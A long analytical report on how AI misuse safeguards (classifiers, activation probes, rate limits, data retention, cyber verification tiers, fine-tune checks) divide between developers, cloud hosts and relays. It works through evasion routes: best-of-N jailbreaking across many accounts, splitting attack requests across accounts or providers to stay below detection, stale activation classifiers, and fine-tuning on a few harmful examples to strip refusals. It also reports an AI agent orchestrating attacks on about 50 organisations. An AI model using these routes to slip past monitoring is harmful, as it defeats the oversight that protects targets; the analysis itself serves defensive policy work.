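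| Where the customer uses Fable 5 | What follows a block | Who arranges the retry |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's apps | An answer from Opus, with a notice | Anthropic, by default |
| Claude API, no fallback set | A refusal code | The customer |
| Claude API, fallback set | An answer from Opus, where Anthropic recommends a fallback for that policy area | Anthropic's servers |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic-managed | As on the Claude API | The customer or Anthropic's servers |
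| Google Cloud, Google-managed | A refusal code | The customer |
| Amazon Bedrock | A refusal code | The customer |

A careless customer may not notice a problem, because monitoring software usually counts errors and a refusal looks like a success. A business that installed no new software could receive a stricter classifier overnight, and its product could start returning blank answers while its dashboards show nothing unusual. Anthropic therefore advises customers to count refusals separately. Classifier updates reach these customers automatically, but whether their products still work depends on what they built beforehand.

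### Filters that belong to the cloud

Cloud companies also run their own filters, with their own rules. Microsoft's filter for models in its Foundry catalogue is a set of classifiers that run alongside the main model. They check text and images for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate each as safe, low, medium or high. An optional classifier checks for jailbreaks, according to Microsoft's setup instructions. Customers choose the level at which blocking begins, so they face the same tradeoff between misses and false alarms as the developer does with its own classifiers.

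How far a customer can loosen Microsoft's filter depends on the model. For OpenAI's models, except audio models, Microsoft turns on default settings that customers can adjust. Customers need Microsoft's approval for full control, which includes turning the filter off. When Microsoft set out the rules in late 2025, only "managed customers" could apply for full control, and the company wasn't accepting any new ones. The rules are looser for other models in the catalogue. Microsoft says customers can switch off filtering for a language model during or after deployment on the endpoints that it runs and bills by use. Microsoft's rules don't give the model's developer a say in either case. A developer that counted on Microsoft's filter to contain a flaw in its open model would be relying on every customer to leave the filter on.

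Customers control Amazon's equivalent, Bedrock Guardrails, from the start. Since April 2026 a company can set filters in one central account and have Bedrock enforce them across all its other accounts. Departments and individual applications can add their own, and Bedrock applies every filter that covers a request, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026). The feature is also available in AWS's government regions. If a model has a flaw and the developer's fix hasn't reached Bedrock yet, a customer that knows what to look for can block it in the meantime, but only for its own staff and products.

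AWS runs its own automated checks on top of these, so a customer may struggle to tell who blocked a request. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock*, written for public-sector customers, attributes refusals to the model's training, the developer's usage policy and AWS's abuse detection, and notes that police analysts reading threats can trigger refusals. The response code sometimes helps identify the source. When AWS's detector for child sexual abuse images blocks a request, the customer gets a 400 error, according to AWS, whereas a block by Claude's classifiers comes back as a successful response.

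A cloud company's filter covers many developers' models at once, including models whose developers have lost interest in them. But it checks for broad categories such as violence or self-harm, so it would probably miss a request to find flaws in code, which looks like ordinary programming. Anthropic based the classifier it trained in June on a detailed report about one technique on one model, and a cloud company is unlikely to build such a specific fix for every model it sells.

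### Checks on the model's internal activations

The classifiers described so far take text as input. Another kind uses the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on its way to an answer. A language model turns each fragment of text into a long list of numbers and transforms the list through many layers. Requests for malware tend to produce different activations from requests for a cake recipe, so a small classifier can learn to tell them apart.

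For GPT-5.6, its mid-2026 model family, OpenAI added classifiers that detect cyber abuse by reading the model's activations. OpenAI presents them as one part of a system that also includes refusals trained into the model, other classifiers and analysis of past traffic. Reading activations is attractive because the main model has already done most of the computation, and a request whose wording disguises its purpose may still be detectable from the activations.

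The simplest version is a weighted sum, s = w · h + b, where h is the list of activations at some layer. The classifier multiplies each activation by its weight in w, adds up the results and adds a constant, b. It flags the request if the score s is above the threshold. The developer finds w and b by running examples labelled harmful or harmless through the model and fitting the values that best separate the two groups.

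Those numbers fit one set of weights. When somebody trains the model further, the same request can produce different activations, say h + d, and the score changes by w · d. Suppose a harmful request scored 1.2 against a threshold of 1.0 (these numbers are also invented). If the new training lowers its score by 0.3, it scores 0.9 and passes. A shift in the other direction would cause false alarms. The change might also be too small to matter, and the only way to know is to run the labelled examples through the altered model and count the errors. If errors have risen, someone has to fit w and b again. This takes much less computation than training a language model, but it requires both the altered weights and a good collection of harmful examples. When a customer fine-tunes a model on a partner's servers, the cloud company has the weights and the developer probably has the examples.

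A classifier that reads the model's internal activations has to be refitted when the developer retrains the model to fix a flaw. A host that installs the new weights but keeps the old classifier may weaken the check without knowing it. A classifier that reads requests as text doesn't have this problem, because changing the weights doesn't change the text.

Activation checks are also less portable than text filters. A relay or a business that buys API access sees only text, so it can add its own text filter but can't read the model's activations. Only whoever runs the model can read them, and for OpenAI's models that is sometimes Microsoft or Amazon.

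### OpenAI's classifiers on Bedrock and Azure

The evidence is better for Bedrock, where AWS's statements suggest that OpenAI's classifiers, or versions of them, run inside AWS's own systems. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna are now generally available* lists real-time misuse classifiers among the model family's safeguards and describes them as working on Bedrock on top of AWS's hardware security. *Take on your most ambitious work with GPT-6 Astra on Amazon Bedrock* states that GPT-6 Astra's automated safeguards watch for misuse in real time, can pause or stop activity, and "work within the Amazon Bedrock service boundary". AWS also keeps classifier-flagged traffic from most OpenAI models for up to 30 days for automated analysis. If the classifiers do run inside AWS's systems, OpenAI would need AWS to install an update.

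AWS also sells OpenAI's models with different safeguards to different customers. Since August 2026, approved customers have been able to use Daybreak Blue, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol whose safeguards Amazon describes as "calibrated for defensive cybersecurity work". They can also apply for GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work, but AWS requires them to enrol with OpenAI first. OpenAI can therefore influence which safeguards a Bedrock customer gets, even though AWS runs the servers.

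Changing the safeguards seems to have made little difference to the most dangerous requests. The Next Web reports OpenAI's own figures for how often its models complete advanced cybersecurity tasks, such as building chains of exploits. Sol completed 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2.0% as Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0%. Daybreak Blue presumably still blocks most offensive work. The figures don't separate classifier blocks from trained refusals, and only the refusals would be copied with Sol's weights.

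AWS's pages on the Claude Fable models have a section on refusals and how to handle them. Its page *GPT-6 Astra* has no such section and refers readers to OpenAI's safety site, so customers moving from Claude to Astra on Bedrock can't assume that their existing refusal handling will work.

It's less clear which classifiers cover OpenAI's models on Azure. Microsoft runs the models itself, so requests there don't pass through OpenAI's monitors. When Microsoft announced Astra in Foundry, it listed content filtering, monitoring and safety evaluations among the controls it offers, and told customers that they remained responsible for choosing suitable ones. It didn't mention OpenAI's cyber classifiers. Microsoft may run copies of them, or it may rely on its own filters, Astra's trained refusals and the restriction of access to approved customers. Its standard filter categories are hate, sexual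 content, violence and self-harm, and don't include hacking. If it runs no copies, Astra has noticeably weaker protection on Azure than through OpenAI.

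## Rate limits and account suspension

Rate limits and suspensions act on the sender, while a classifier evaluates text regardless of who sent it. To use them against misuse, a company needs an account to act on, a record of the account's activity, and the power to limit or suspend it. A developer that sells through its own API has all three. When users get access through a cloud company or reseller, two or three companies may split these among themselves, and none may be able to act without the others.

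### Who holds the account and who sets the limits

Anthropic sells Claude through enough routes to show most of the ways a developer and a cloud provider can divide control over access and rate limits. On its own API, Anthropic issues the keys and sets the limits. On Claude Platform on AWS, customers create and cancel their keys in the AWS console, and AWS handles membership through its own permissions system, while Anthropic manages the limits outside AWS's quota system, according to AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*. Either company can cut off a customer who misbehaves, Anthropic by rejecting requests and AWS by refusing the sign-in.

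Anthropic also runs the model in Microsoft Foundry, where customers sign in with Microsoft's identity system and track their usage through Azure. On Google Cloud, the company that manages a version of Claude processes that version's data, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Google also sets the quotas for the version it manages, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*.

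| Where the customer uses Claude | Who signs the customer in | Who processes the data | Who sets usage limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Anthropic | Customers request them through Azure |
| Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google | Google | Google |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS |

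A quota of zero can have the same effect as a ban. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Anthropic Claude quotas stuck at 0*, a customer complained that Google Cloud had set every Claude quota on their project to zero. Google's system refused an increase because of "not enough usage history", and a test call to Claude Sonnet 5 returned the error code for too many requests. This is one customer's account, and Google may have been rationing scarce capacity, but it shows that Google can keep a customer off Claude without any action by Anthropic.

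AWS has a slower procedure for suspected abuse on Bedrock. If its automated systems find a likely violation, AWS may email the address on the account to ask for an explanation. It may then suspend the customer's access to one model, or to all of Bedrock, if the customer has broken the terms or doesn't reply (AWS). The email is a good way to warn a company that somebody has stolen its key, but it works poorly when customers are doing the harm themselves, because they learn that AWS has noticed.

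### What a cap on requests can do

Best-of-N jailbreaking is the attack that rate limits suit best. The attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request and hopes that one gets through. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. With k accounts, each limited to r requests an hour, that takes about

T = 1 / (p × r × k) hours.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in a hundred of an attacker's attempts works. With one account and a limit of 600 requests an hour, the attacker needs about ten minutes to succeed. Cutting the limit to 10 an hour raises that to about ten hours, but opening 20 accounts reduces it to half an hour. A rate limit therefore protects a model only as well as the operator checks who is opening accounts.

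A rate limit also hinders honest customers more than it hinders a patient attacker. A coding agent can send hundreds of requests while fixing a single bug, so a limit of 10 an hour would make it useless. O'Brien and colleagues therefore exempted some customers from the cap in their hypothetical emergency. Such exemptions again require knowing who the customers are.

Commercial rate limits are also poorly suited to dealing with a flaw in one model. Anthropic's lowest tier limits requests per minute, and the amount of text going in and coming out, for each workspace (a subdivision of a customer's account). It pools the limits by model family, so one allowance covers Opus 4.7, 4.6, 4.5 and earlier Opus models, and another covers the Sonnet models (AWS). If Anthropic found a fault in Opus 4.7 and tightened the shared allowance, it would also restrict customers using Opus 4.6, while Sonnet limits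 would stay the same. To cap only the faulty model in an emergency, Anthropic would need a separate limit for it.

### Why one request at a time is not enough

In some misuse, no single request looks harmful. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations, which Anthropic reported in September 2026. An AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Any one of those tasks may look like routine system administration on its own.

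A record of a sender's requests can justify suspicion that no single request would. Suppose again that honest users outnumber attackers a thousand to one, and that an attacker splits the work into 40 requests, each of which an attacker is only 1.2 times as likely to send as an ordinary programmer. After one request, the chance that the sender is an attacker is about 0.12%, too low to justify blocking it. If the 40 requests are independent evidence, their ratios multiply to about 1,470 (1.2 to the power of 40), which turns odds of 1 to 1,000 into roughly 1.5 to 1, or a chance of about 60%. That is enough to justify a closer look, but not a ban.

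This works only if somebody stores the requests for long enough and can tell that they belong together. If an attacker sends them from 40 unconnected accounts, the chance for each request goes back to 0.12%. If the operator deletes each request after 30 days and the attacker spreads the work evenly over four months, only about ten requests are ever on file at once, and the chance never rises above 0.6%.

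A stolen key is a different problem because the account is genuine. Anthropic has seen thieves misuse business customers' credentials, and its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that this is hard to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour. To recognise abnormal behaviour, an operator needs a record of normal behaviour. If it finds a thief, it does better to cancel the key than to suspend the whole account, which would punish the victim.

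### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Many business customers had an arrangement called zero data retention, under which their prompts and answers were not stored after each request. Anthropic ended this for its strongest models on 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires everything customers send to these models and receive from them to be stored for 30 days, on every platform that offers them. The rule did not affect people using Claude's consumer apps, whose conversations Anthropic already kept.

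Anthropic's staff can't read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain cases, such as when an automated system has flagged it, and a log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for more than 30 days, and may keep them for up to two years, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft tells employees to avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

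Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models the rule applies to, which by November 2026 included Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the matching Mythos versions. Anthropic says its policies for these models apply wherever they are sold. This is a sensible way to write a rule for resold copies. But although a rule can formally cover Bedrock from the day Anthropic issues it, the record exists only if AWS builds something to keep it.

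The rule met resistance. Anthropic had predicted that it would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" (quoted in Metz, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). Microsoft, which sells Fable 5 in Foundry, told its own employees to avoid the model. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* quotes a German user who called the rule a deal breaker and a commenter with health data who doubted that sharing the data was legal without a further agreement with Anthropic. These customers could keep zero retention by staying on Opus 4.8. The rule may therefore have driven away some of the customers least likely to misuse the model, although careful companies' accounts are also the ones most worth stealing.

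### Who reads the records on Bedrock

Until June, Bedrock's monitoring was fully automated and it stored no prompts or answers, so it kept almost nothing that could reveal a pattern of misuse. AWS reserved the right to share classifier metrics with model developers, so Anthropic might have learned that many requests had scored high for violence, but it couldn't have read them.

Bedrock customers had to switch on a new setting, "provider_data_share", before they could use Fable 5. AWS explained that Anthropic required 30 days' storage and human review, and warned that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". But Anthropic's help article said that text stored for Bedrock stays in AWS. Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* pointed out the contradiction and suggested that both statements could be true if AWS stored the text and Anthropic's classifiers and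 reviewers read it there. It complained that neither company had given a clear answer in writing.

Securosis also objected to how AWS introduced the setting. Anyone with the right key could turn on data sharing for a whole account with a single command, and AWS had not warned security teams that the command existed. Many companies used Bedrock mainly because model developers never saw their data.

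The arrangement lasted three days before Anthropic had to withdraw the model. By the time Fable 5.1 came out, AWS had replaced that arrangement with the current mode, "aws_review", in which its own staff do the reviewing. AWS now labels the first mode "legacy" and treats customers who still have it switched on the same as everyone else. It says that it doesn't support sharing content with developers "today", a statement that doesn't cover those three days in June.

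The setting is a permission, and how much of it AWS uses depends on the model. AWS ranks the modes from "none", through "default" and "aws_review", to "provider_data_share", and each model has a minimum. Fable 5's minimum is "aws_review", so a customer set to "none" can't use it. Opus 4.8 accepts "none", and AWS stores nothing from it even when the customer has allowed human review. A company can also restrict all its departments to "none", which prevents them from using Fable 5. Customers can therefore refuse to leave a record, but they can't then use models that require a higher mode unless they have an exemption. For Claude models, Anthropic decides who gets one, even on AWS's servers.

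AWS keeps all traffic from Fable 5 and 5.1, but only flagged traffic from most OpenAI models (AWS). If the attack in 40 pieces were run on one of those OpenAI models, AWS would store none of it, because no piece would trip a classifier. Keeping only flagged requests helps with an attacker who is caught now and then, but it can't reveal one whose requests all pass.

### Leaving the records with the customer

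On 1 September 2026, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets a customer keep the stored text in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers, including large American banks. A public beta opened to eligible customers on 23 November, according to Abdullahi in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*.

The requests and answers go into the customer's storage, and Anthropic and the cloud companies keep no copies afterwards. Software then runs what Metz calls "occasional 15-minute scans" of the stored text, looking for patterns such as an attempt to develop a cyberweapon or a sudden change from how a key's owner normally uses it. If it finds one, it opens a Safety Case, a short file with the type of harm, the status of the case and the conversations' ID numbers, but none of their text. The customer's security team looks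 up those conversations, decides what to do and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic also gets an alert, but can't open the conversations.

The arrangement suits cases where the customer is the victim. A bank whose key has been stolen, or whose AI agent has started breaking into an internal database, wants to know at once, and its staff can judge better than Anthropic's whether the activity was authorised. Those staff also have to review the alerts. In *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Help Net Security warned security managers that "the alert queue is now yours to staff".

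This approach works badly when the customer is the attacker, because the alert reveals the investigation to the suspect and the evidence is on the suspect's own servers. Anthropic would have to either accept the customer's explanation or suspend the account based on a category label. Anthropic reduces this risk by limiting who is eligible, since a large bank is unlikely to be a front for hackers. The approach would be much harder to defend if Anthropic offered it to anyone with a credit card.

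In September, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero data retention on Fable for their own internal use until the new system was ready. AWS honours this on Bedrock until 31 December 2026. During that time, Anthropic's usage policy and real-time classifiers still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the offer, but nobody can look for patterns across those customers' requests because the requests aren't stored.

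Who runs the monitoring depends on the platform. On Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs it, and all the data stays inside that company's systems (Help Net Security). The software is still Anthropic's, according to Metz, so AWS and Google would presumably have to install Anthropic's updates before their customers were protected against new kinds of attack. Microsoft Foundry wasn't part of the beta when it opened. Anthropic already runs Claude there itself, but, as with the looser biology classifier, running the servers didn't make its safeguards arrive any sooner.

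According to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*, OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August and also offers zero retention on its most advanced models to eligible customers. It is testing private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even while its computers process them. If that works, OpenAI will have no text to store or review, so any search for patterns would have to run inside the sealed system and send out only its results.

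### Google and Microsoft

Google's consent setting resembles Bedrock's original one. For a model that requires data sharing, Google Cloud rejects a request unless the customer has named the model's developer as a company that may receive the data. Customers can name Anthropic. But according to Anthropic's June help article, the stored text stays in Google Cloud, so "sharing" may again mean that Anthropic reads it there.

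For Claude models without a retention requirement, the Google-managed service leaves record-keeping to the customer. Anthropic recommends that these customers switch on Google's logging service and keep at least 30 days of logs. The logs will help an honest company find out what a rogue employee did, but a customer planning an attack will not switch logging on.

Microsoft monitors the OpenAI models it hosts without passing any text to OpenAI. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, Microsoft also has its own approval process for customers who want zero retention, so approval from OpenAI presumably doesn't carry over to Azure.

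Attackers are harder to detect when they split their requests between companies that keep separate records. Suppose the attacker with 40 requests sends 20 to OpenAI's API and 20 to the same model on Azure. Each company's evidence then multiplies the odds that the customer is an attacker by about 38 instead of 1,470, which leaves the probability under 4%. Neither company would investigate, though their combined records would have put the probability above 50%. Sharing a list of suspect customers would help, as long as the companies had grounds to put the attacker on it.

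### Safeguards set account by account

Rate limits and suspensions restrict an account, but an operator can also use what it knows about a customer to loosen safeguards for that customer. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* does this for security professionals, whose legitimate work often looks like hacking and so sets off Claude's classifiers.

The programme has had three tiers since October 2026. Defense Access is for tasks like investigating break-ins and analysing malware. Red Team Access lets up to 75 people in an organisation write exploits and carry out authorised attacks. Specialized Access lets up to 25 people test systems such as power grids and the networks banks use to pay each other, and Anthropic reviews applications for it with the US government. The tiers cover Mythos models from 5.1 onward and Opus and Sonnet models from 5.5 onward. They change only the cybersecurity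 safeguards, so the biology classifier still applies to a verified penetration tester.

A customer who uses Claude through a cloud company can join by linking the cloud account. The applicant creates a free Anthropic account, passes an identity check, and completes a setup step in the AWS, Google or Microsoft account to prove control of it. An organisation can link up to ten AWS accounts or Google projects, and then turns on its tier for each. Approval doesn't extend to other organisations, even those with the same owner.

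Anthropic thereby learns the identity of people it would otherwise know mainly as another company's customers. It can also narrow or withdraw their access whenever it sees activity that breaks its policies. A customer who loses a tier can still use Claude, under the ordinary safeguards. This penalty is milder than suspension, so Anthropic can impose it with less fear of cutting off a hospital or a power company by mistake. Where the cloud company runs the servers, its software presumably still has to carry out the change.

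Many of the programme's detailed rules are meant to keep user identities accurate. Defense Access requires customers to replace their API keys at least every seven days and will stop accepting long-lived keys on 15 December 2026, so a stolen key soon stops working. In Anthropic's own console, an organisation that puts more people on a restricted tier than the tier allows loses the programme's access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

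Bedrock is the exception. The programme requires customers to accept data retention, so that Anthropic can watch for abuse of the looser safeguards, and by default requires human review of automated flags. Anthropic says it limits access because Bedrock "doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags". That seems to contradict AWS, which tells customers that its staff may review flagged Fable traffic.

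The two accounts probably describe different models. AWS reviews content only for models whose developer demands it, and its documentation names only Fable 5 and 5.1. The verification programme covers models such as Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, but not Fable. If AWS treats the covered models as it treats Opus 4.8, it stores none of their content and has nothing to review. Anthropic could also mean review by its own staff, which AWS says it doesn't support for any model. On either reading, AWS's review system for Fable doesn't help a security team that wants looser safeguards on Opus.

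For now, only organisations that already have an exemption from data retention can use the programme on Bedrock. The programme normally requires customers' records, but Anthropic has vetted these organisations separately and decided that it can do without theirs. For other Bedrock customers, it wants records that Bedrock doesn't supply. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards should close this gap, and Anthropic says that Bedrock customers who have it can apply. In early December, Anthropic still described this as a future step, although the public beta already included Bedrock. It is probably waiting for the full release.

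### Users behind a relay

Suppose a company sells a talking toy that sends each child's words to the company's server, which passes them to OpenAI's API under a single key. If a parent discovers that the toy gives dangerous advice about matches, OpenAI can suspend the company's account, and every toy the company has sold will stop responding. Suspension is a crude measure, but it fits here because the fault is in the product and every child who has one is exposed to it.

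Suspending an account works poorly if the company sells a coding editor and one of its 50,000 users is writing malware. The developer may hesitate for days, because a suspension would also stop the other 49,999 users' work.

A relay can let the developer act against a single user by attaching a code to each request that stands for the user who sent it, such as a scrambled version of the user's account number. The developer can then see that the same person sent 40 unusual requests, refuse further requests with that code, or ask the relay to close the account, all without learning the user's name. This depends on the relay keeping each user to one code. A banned user may be able to get a new code by signing up again with a different email address, and a relay that cares more about sales than safety could issue new codes itself. If the relay sends no codes, the developer can't tell which requests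 came from the same user, so one attacker's pattern is hard to find among thousands of other people's requests.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program uses a stricter solution for some relays, which Anthropic calls third-party platforms powered by Claude. A customer asks the platform for an enrolment link, verifies directly with Anthropic, and turns on a tier for that platform. Anthropic can then set the safeguards for that customer without changing them for the relay's other customers. The platform has to supply the link, and customers can get only Defense or Red Team Access this way.

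Anthropic is more cautious about businesses that want to sell products or services using these looser safeguards. A security firm may apply to use Claude on a client's behalf if its own staff run the model and check the results before the client gets them. It may also apply to sell a defensive product whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products in which customers can write their own prompts, and it may remove businesses from the programme if they serve customers without its approval. These rules deal with the problem of unknown users by denying them direct access to the model.

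Anthropic still has to notice when somebody breaks its rules. An account whose owner secretly resells access looks at first like one busy customer. Signs of reselling, such as requests at all hours on as many unrelated subjects as 300 people might raise, show up only over many requests, so catching a reseller takes the same stored records as catching an attacker who works slowly. On Bedrock, AWS would have to spot these signs, because Anthropic sees none of the text. Price can also be a clue. When a reseller such as APIYI offers a model at half price, it's reasonable to ask whether the developer agreed to the arrangement.

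A relay that obeys a suspension may still have some access to the model. If Anthropic suspended the coding editor Cursor, customers who had connected their own Bedrock accounts could keep using Claude in it. Anthropic could ask AWS to cut them off, but AWS would have no Cursor account to close, only the accounts of customers who had done nothing wrong.

The same is true of Anthropic's own software. When a customer runs Claude Code through Bedrock or Google's managed service, it signs in with the customer's cloud credentials (Anthropic). Someone whose Anthropic account has been closed could therefore keep using it until AWS or Google closed their cloud account too.

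## Copies that customers have fine-tuned

A company that hosts a fine-tuned model can cut off a customer's access by suspending their account, as it can with any other model. Fixes that a developer trains into its model are harder to pass on, because customers who fine-tuned the previous version keep using the weights they made from it until somebody trains a replacement.

### What an adapter adds to a model

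Customers can fine-tune a model in two ways, according to Google Cloud's guide to tuning Gemini. Full fine-tuning updates every weight and takes a lot of computing power. Adapter tuning trains a small number of extra weights, often on a few hundred examples, and costs much less.

Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. The usual kind of adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves each matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A, so the model computes with W + B × A. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. In an adapter of rank 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so together they hold 64,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

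An invented layer with only four weights shows the arithmetic. It receives two numbers about a request, m for how medical it is and h for how harmful, and produces one score for answering and one for refusing. The higher score wins. With a semicolon marking the start of a new row, let

W = [2 1 ; 0 4]

so that the answering score is 2m + h and the refusing score is 4h. A company that makes an assistant for clinics trains an adapter on harmless medical questions, and the training arrives at

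B × A = [1 ; 0] × [2 0] = [2 0 ; 0 0]

which adds 2m to the answering score. The company's fine-tune therefore computes with [4 1 ; 0 4]. Later the developer decides that the model refuses too weakly and releases a corrected base in which the 4 is a 6.

| Copy | Harmless medical question (m = 1, h = 0) | Harmful medical question (m = 1, h = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original base | 2 against 0, answers | 3 against 4, refuses |
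| Clinic company's fine-tune | 4 against 0, answers | 5 against 4, answers |
| Corrected base | 2 against 0, answers | 3 against 6, refuses |
| Fine-tune after the correction | 4 against 0, answers | 5 against 4, answers |
| Old adapter on the corrected base | 4 against 0, answers | 5 against 6, refuses |

The company's training data contained nothing harmful, but its fine-tuned copy answers the harmful question because training raised the answering score for all medical questions. The developer's correction doesn't change the company's copy, which still contains the old 4.

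The last row suggests a shortcut, loading the old adapter on the new base, which might work when the two versions are nearly identical. But retraining a model changes weights in many layers, so the numbers that reach this layer may no longer mean the same thing. Suppose that in the new version h arrives first and m second. The old adapter now adds 2h to the answering score, so it raises the score only for harmful requests, and the clinic company loses the whole benefit of its training. A real update wouldn't swap two inputs so exactly, but the adapter's numbers fit only the base it was trained on, so the customer has to train a new adapter and test the result.

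Google's tools for Gemini work on the same principle. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference entry for programmers, describes a "rebase" operation that takes a model tuned on one base version and retunes it on another, creating a new training job and a new tuned model. Customers who use an untuned Gemini model can get newer versions automatically, because Google offers names that always point to the latest stable version (Google Cloud). Customers with a tuned model have to request a rebase.

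### Measures that still work, by host

A developer that hosts its customers' fine-tunes can use nearly every measure on them that it uses on its own models, except retraining the base model and editing the system prompts of its own apps. It can add a new text classifier, cap usage or close the customer's account. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says the company runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models. OpenAI also sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, warns organisations that repeatedly send high-risk ones, and ends their access to GPT-5 if they continue, usually after seven days. It describes that process for GPT-5 and later models, so fine-tunes of older models such as GPT-4.1 may not be subject to it.

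In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer described fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into plans for analysing it. The model passed OpenAI's safety tests, but when the customer repeated the job with the same data and settings, the new model failed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this, and that new jobs should work. The failure seems to have been a false alarm, but it illustrates a limit of checking models when they are fine-tuned. If OpenAI makes the test stricter, it blocks new fine-tunes that fail, but a model that passed last month may stay in service unless OpenAI tests it again.

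Microsoft runs two safety checks before customers can use a fine-tuned model, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. It first screens the training data for the kinds of harm its standard content filters cover, such as violence and hate, and the job fails if there is too much. After training, it simulates conversations with the model and blocks deployment if the model produces harmful content too often. Customers can't change the thresholds, although they can adjust the content filters that run once the model is in use. Neither check covers hacking or biology, so a model that had stopped refusing to write malware could pass.

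AWS says it may run its abuse classifiers on models that customers have fine-tuned on Bedrock, just as it may on the originals. Its automated tests can also fail a fine-tuning job if the new model's answers break the developer's licence terms or policies, and AWS may bill the customer for the failed job. Microsoft doesn't charge for jobs that fail its safety tests.

These are the cloud companies' own measures. The developer of the base model can ask for a new one, but the cloud company has to install it, and a check that reads the model's activations would also need refitting for each fine-tune. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) proposes a more thorough audit, in which a language model with access to the training data, the original model and the fine-tune looks for suspicious patterns, questions both models and assigns a risk level. Only the host has the training data and both models.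 After somebody reports a new flaw, the host could presumably repeat the audit on existing fine-tunes, which would recheck models that passed an older test.

If a customer runs its fine-tuned copy from downloaded weights or on machines it manages, the requests don't pass through anyone else's classifier. The developer can still publish a warning, suggest prompt text or enforce the licence. A cloud company can shut down machines it rents out.

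### Fine-tunes that outlast the model they came from

A developer usually works on newer models once it has scheduled an old one for retirement. Fine-tunes of the old model may still be running, and how long they last depends on the host.

OpenAI's policy is to shut down fine-tuned versions on the same schedule as their base models (OpenAI). In the summer of 2026, Microsoft planned to retire the base models first, then stop new training, and keep existing fine-tuned models running longer. The two companies' dates for GPT-4.1 differ considerably.

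| GPT-4.1 | Base model closes | New fine-tuning ends | Existing fine-tunes close |
|---|---|---|---|
| On OpenAI's own API | 14 January 2027 | 6 January 2027, for active existing customers | 14 January 2027 |
| On Microsoft Foundry | 14 October 2026 | No earlier than 14 April 2027, for existing customers | 14 October 2027 |

Under this plan, an existing Microsoft customer can make new copies of GPT-4.1 for at least six months after Microsoft stops selling the original. Existing copies will keep running for nine months after OpenAI closes its own. If somebody finds a serious flaw in GPT-4.1 in the summer of 2027, most of the affected copies may be on Microsoft's servers, and OpenAI will have little commercial reason to retrain a model it no longer sells.

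Microsoft has used this continuity as a selling point, promising customers that from April 2026 it would be the only provider of fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI is winding down its own service. It closed fine-tuning in May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and in July to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.

AWS's policy is closer to OpenAI's. AWS's *Model lifecycle* covers models launched since 7 September 2026, and *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* covers older ones. Under both, a model that is due to retire first enters a "Legacy" state, in which customers can deploy their existing fine-tunes but can't start new fine-tuning jobs on it. AWS tells them to move to another model before the end-of-life date, after which requests fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the developer. Llama 3.1 8B became Legacy in AWS's American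 regions on 30 September 2026 and reaches end of life on 30 March 2027. During those six months, a customer who discovers that a fine-tune no longer refuses harmful requests can't retrain from the base model on Bedrock, but can add a filter or change models.

Google's policy is less clear. Google Cloud blocks new access to tuning a month before a model retires, but its lifecycle policy of March 2026 didn't specify what would happen to models that customers had already tuned. A notice that the customer dflorez posted on Google's forum lists fine-tuned versions of Gemini 1.5 as discontinued along with their base models. Another customer, Cristobal, wrote in *Will discontinuation of Gemini 2.0 flash expire tuned model* that his tuned model was set to expire on the base model's retirement date, and asked whether he would have to pay for the tuning again. The reply told him to watch the documentation.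 Google is still expanding its tuning business, and made fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

Hosts screen training data because of a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service on a handful of explicitly harmful examples. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the work, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024), reports that ten examples were enough to override many of the safeguards in both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat. The GPT-3.5 job cost less than $0.20, and the resulting models complied with requests for malware and hate speech (Stanford HAI).

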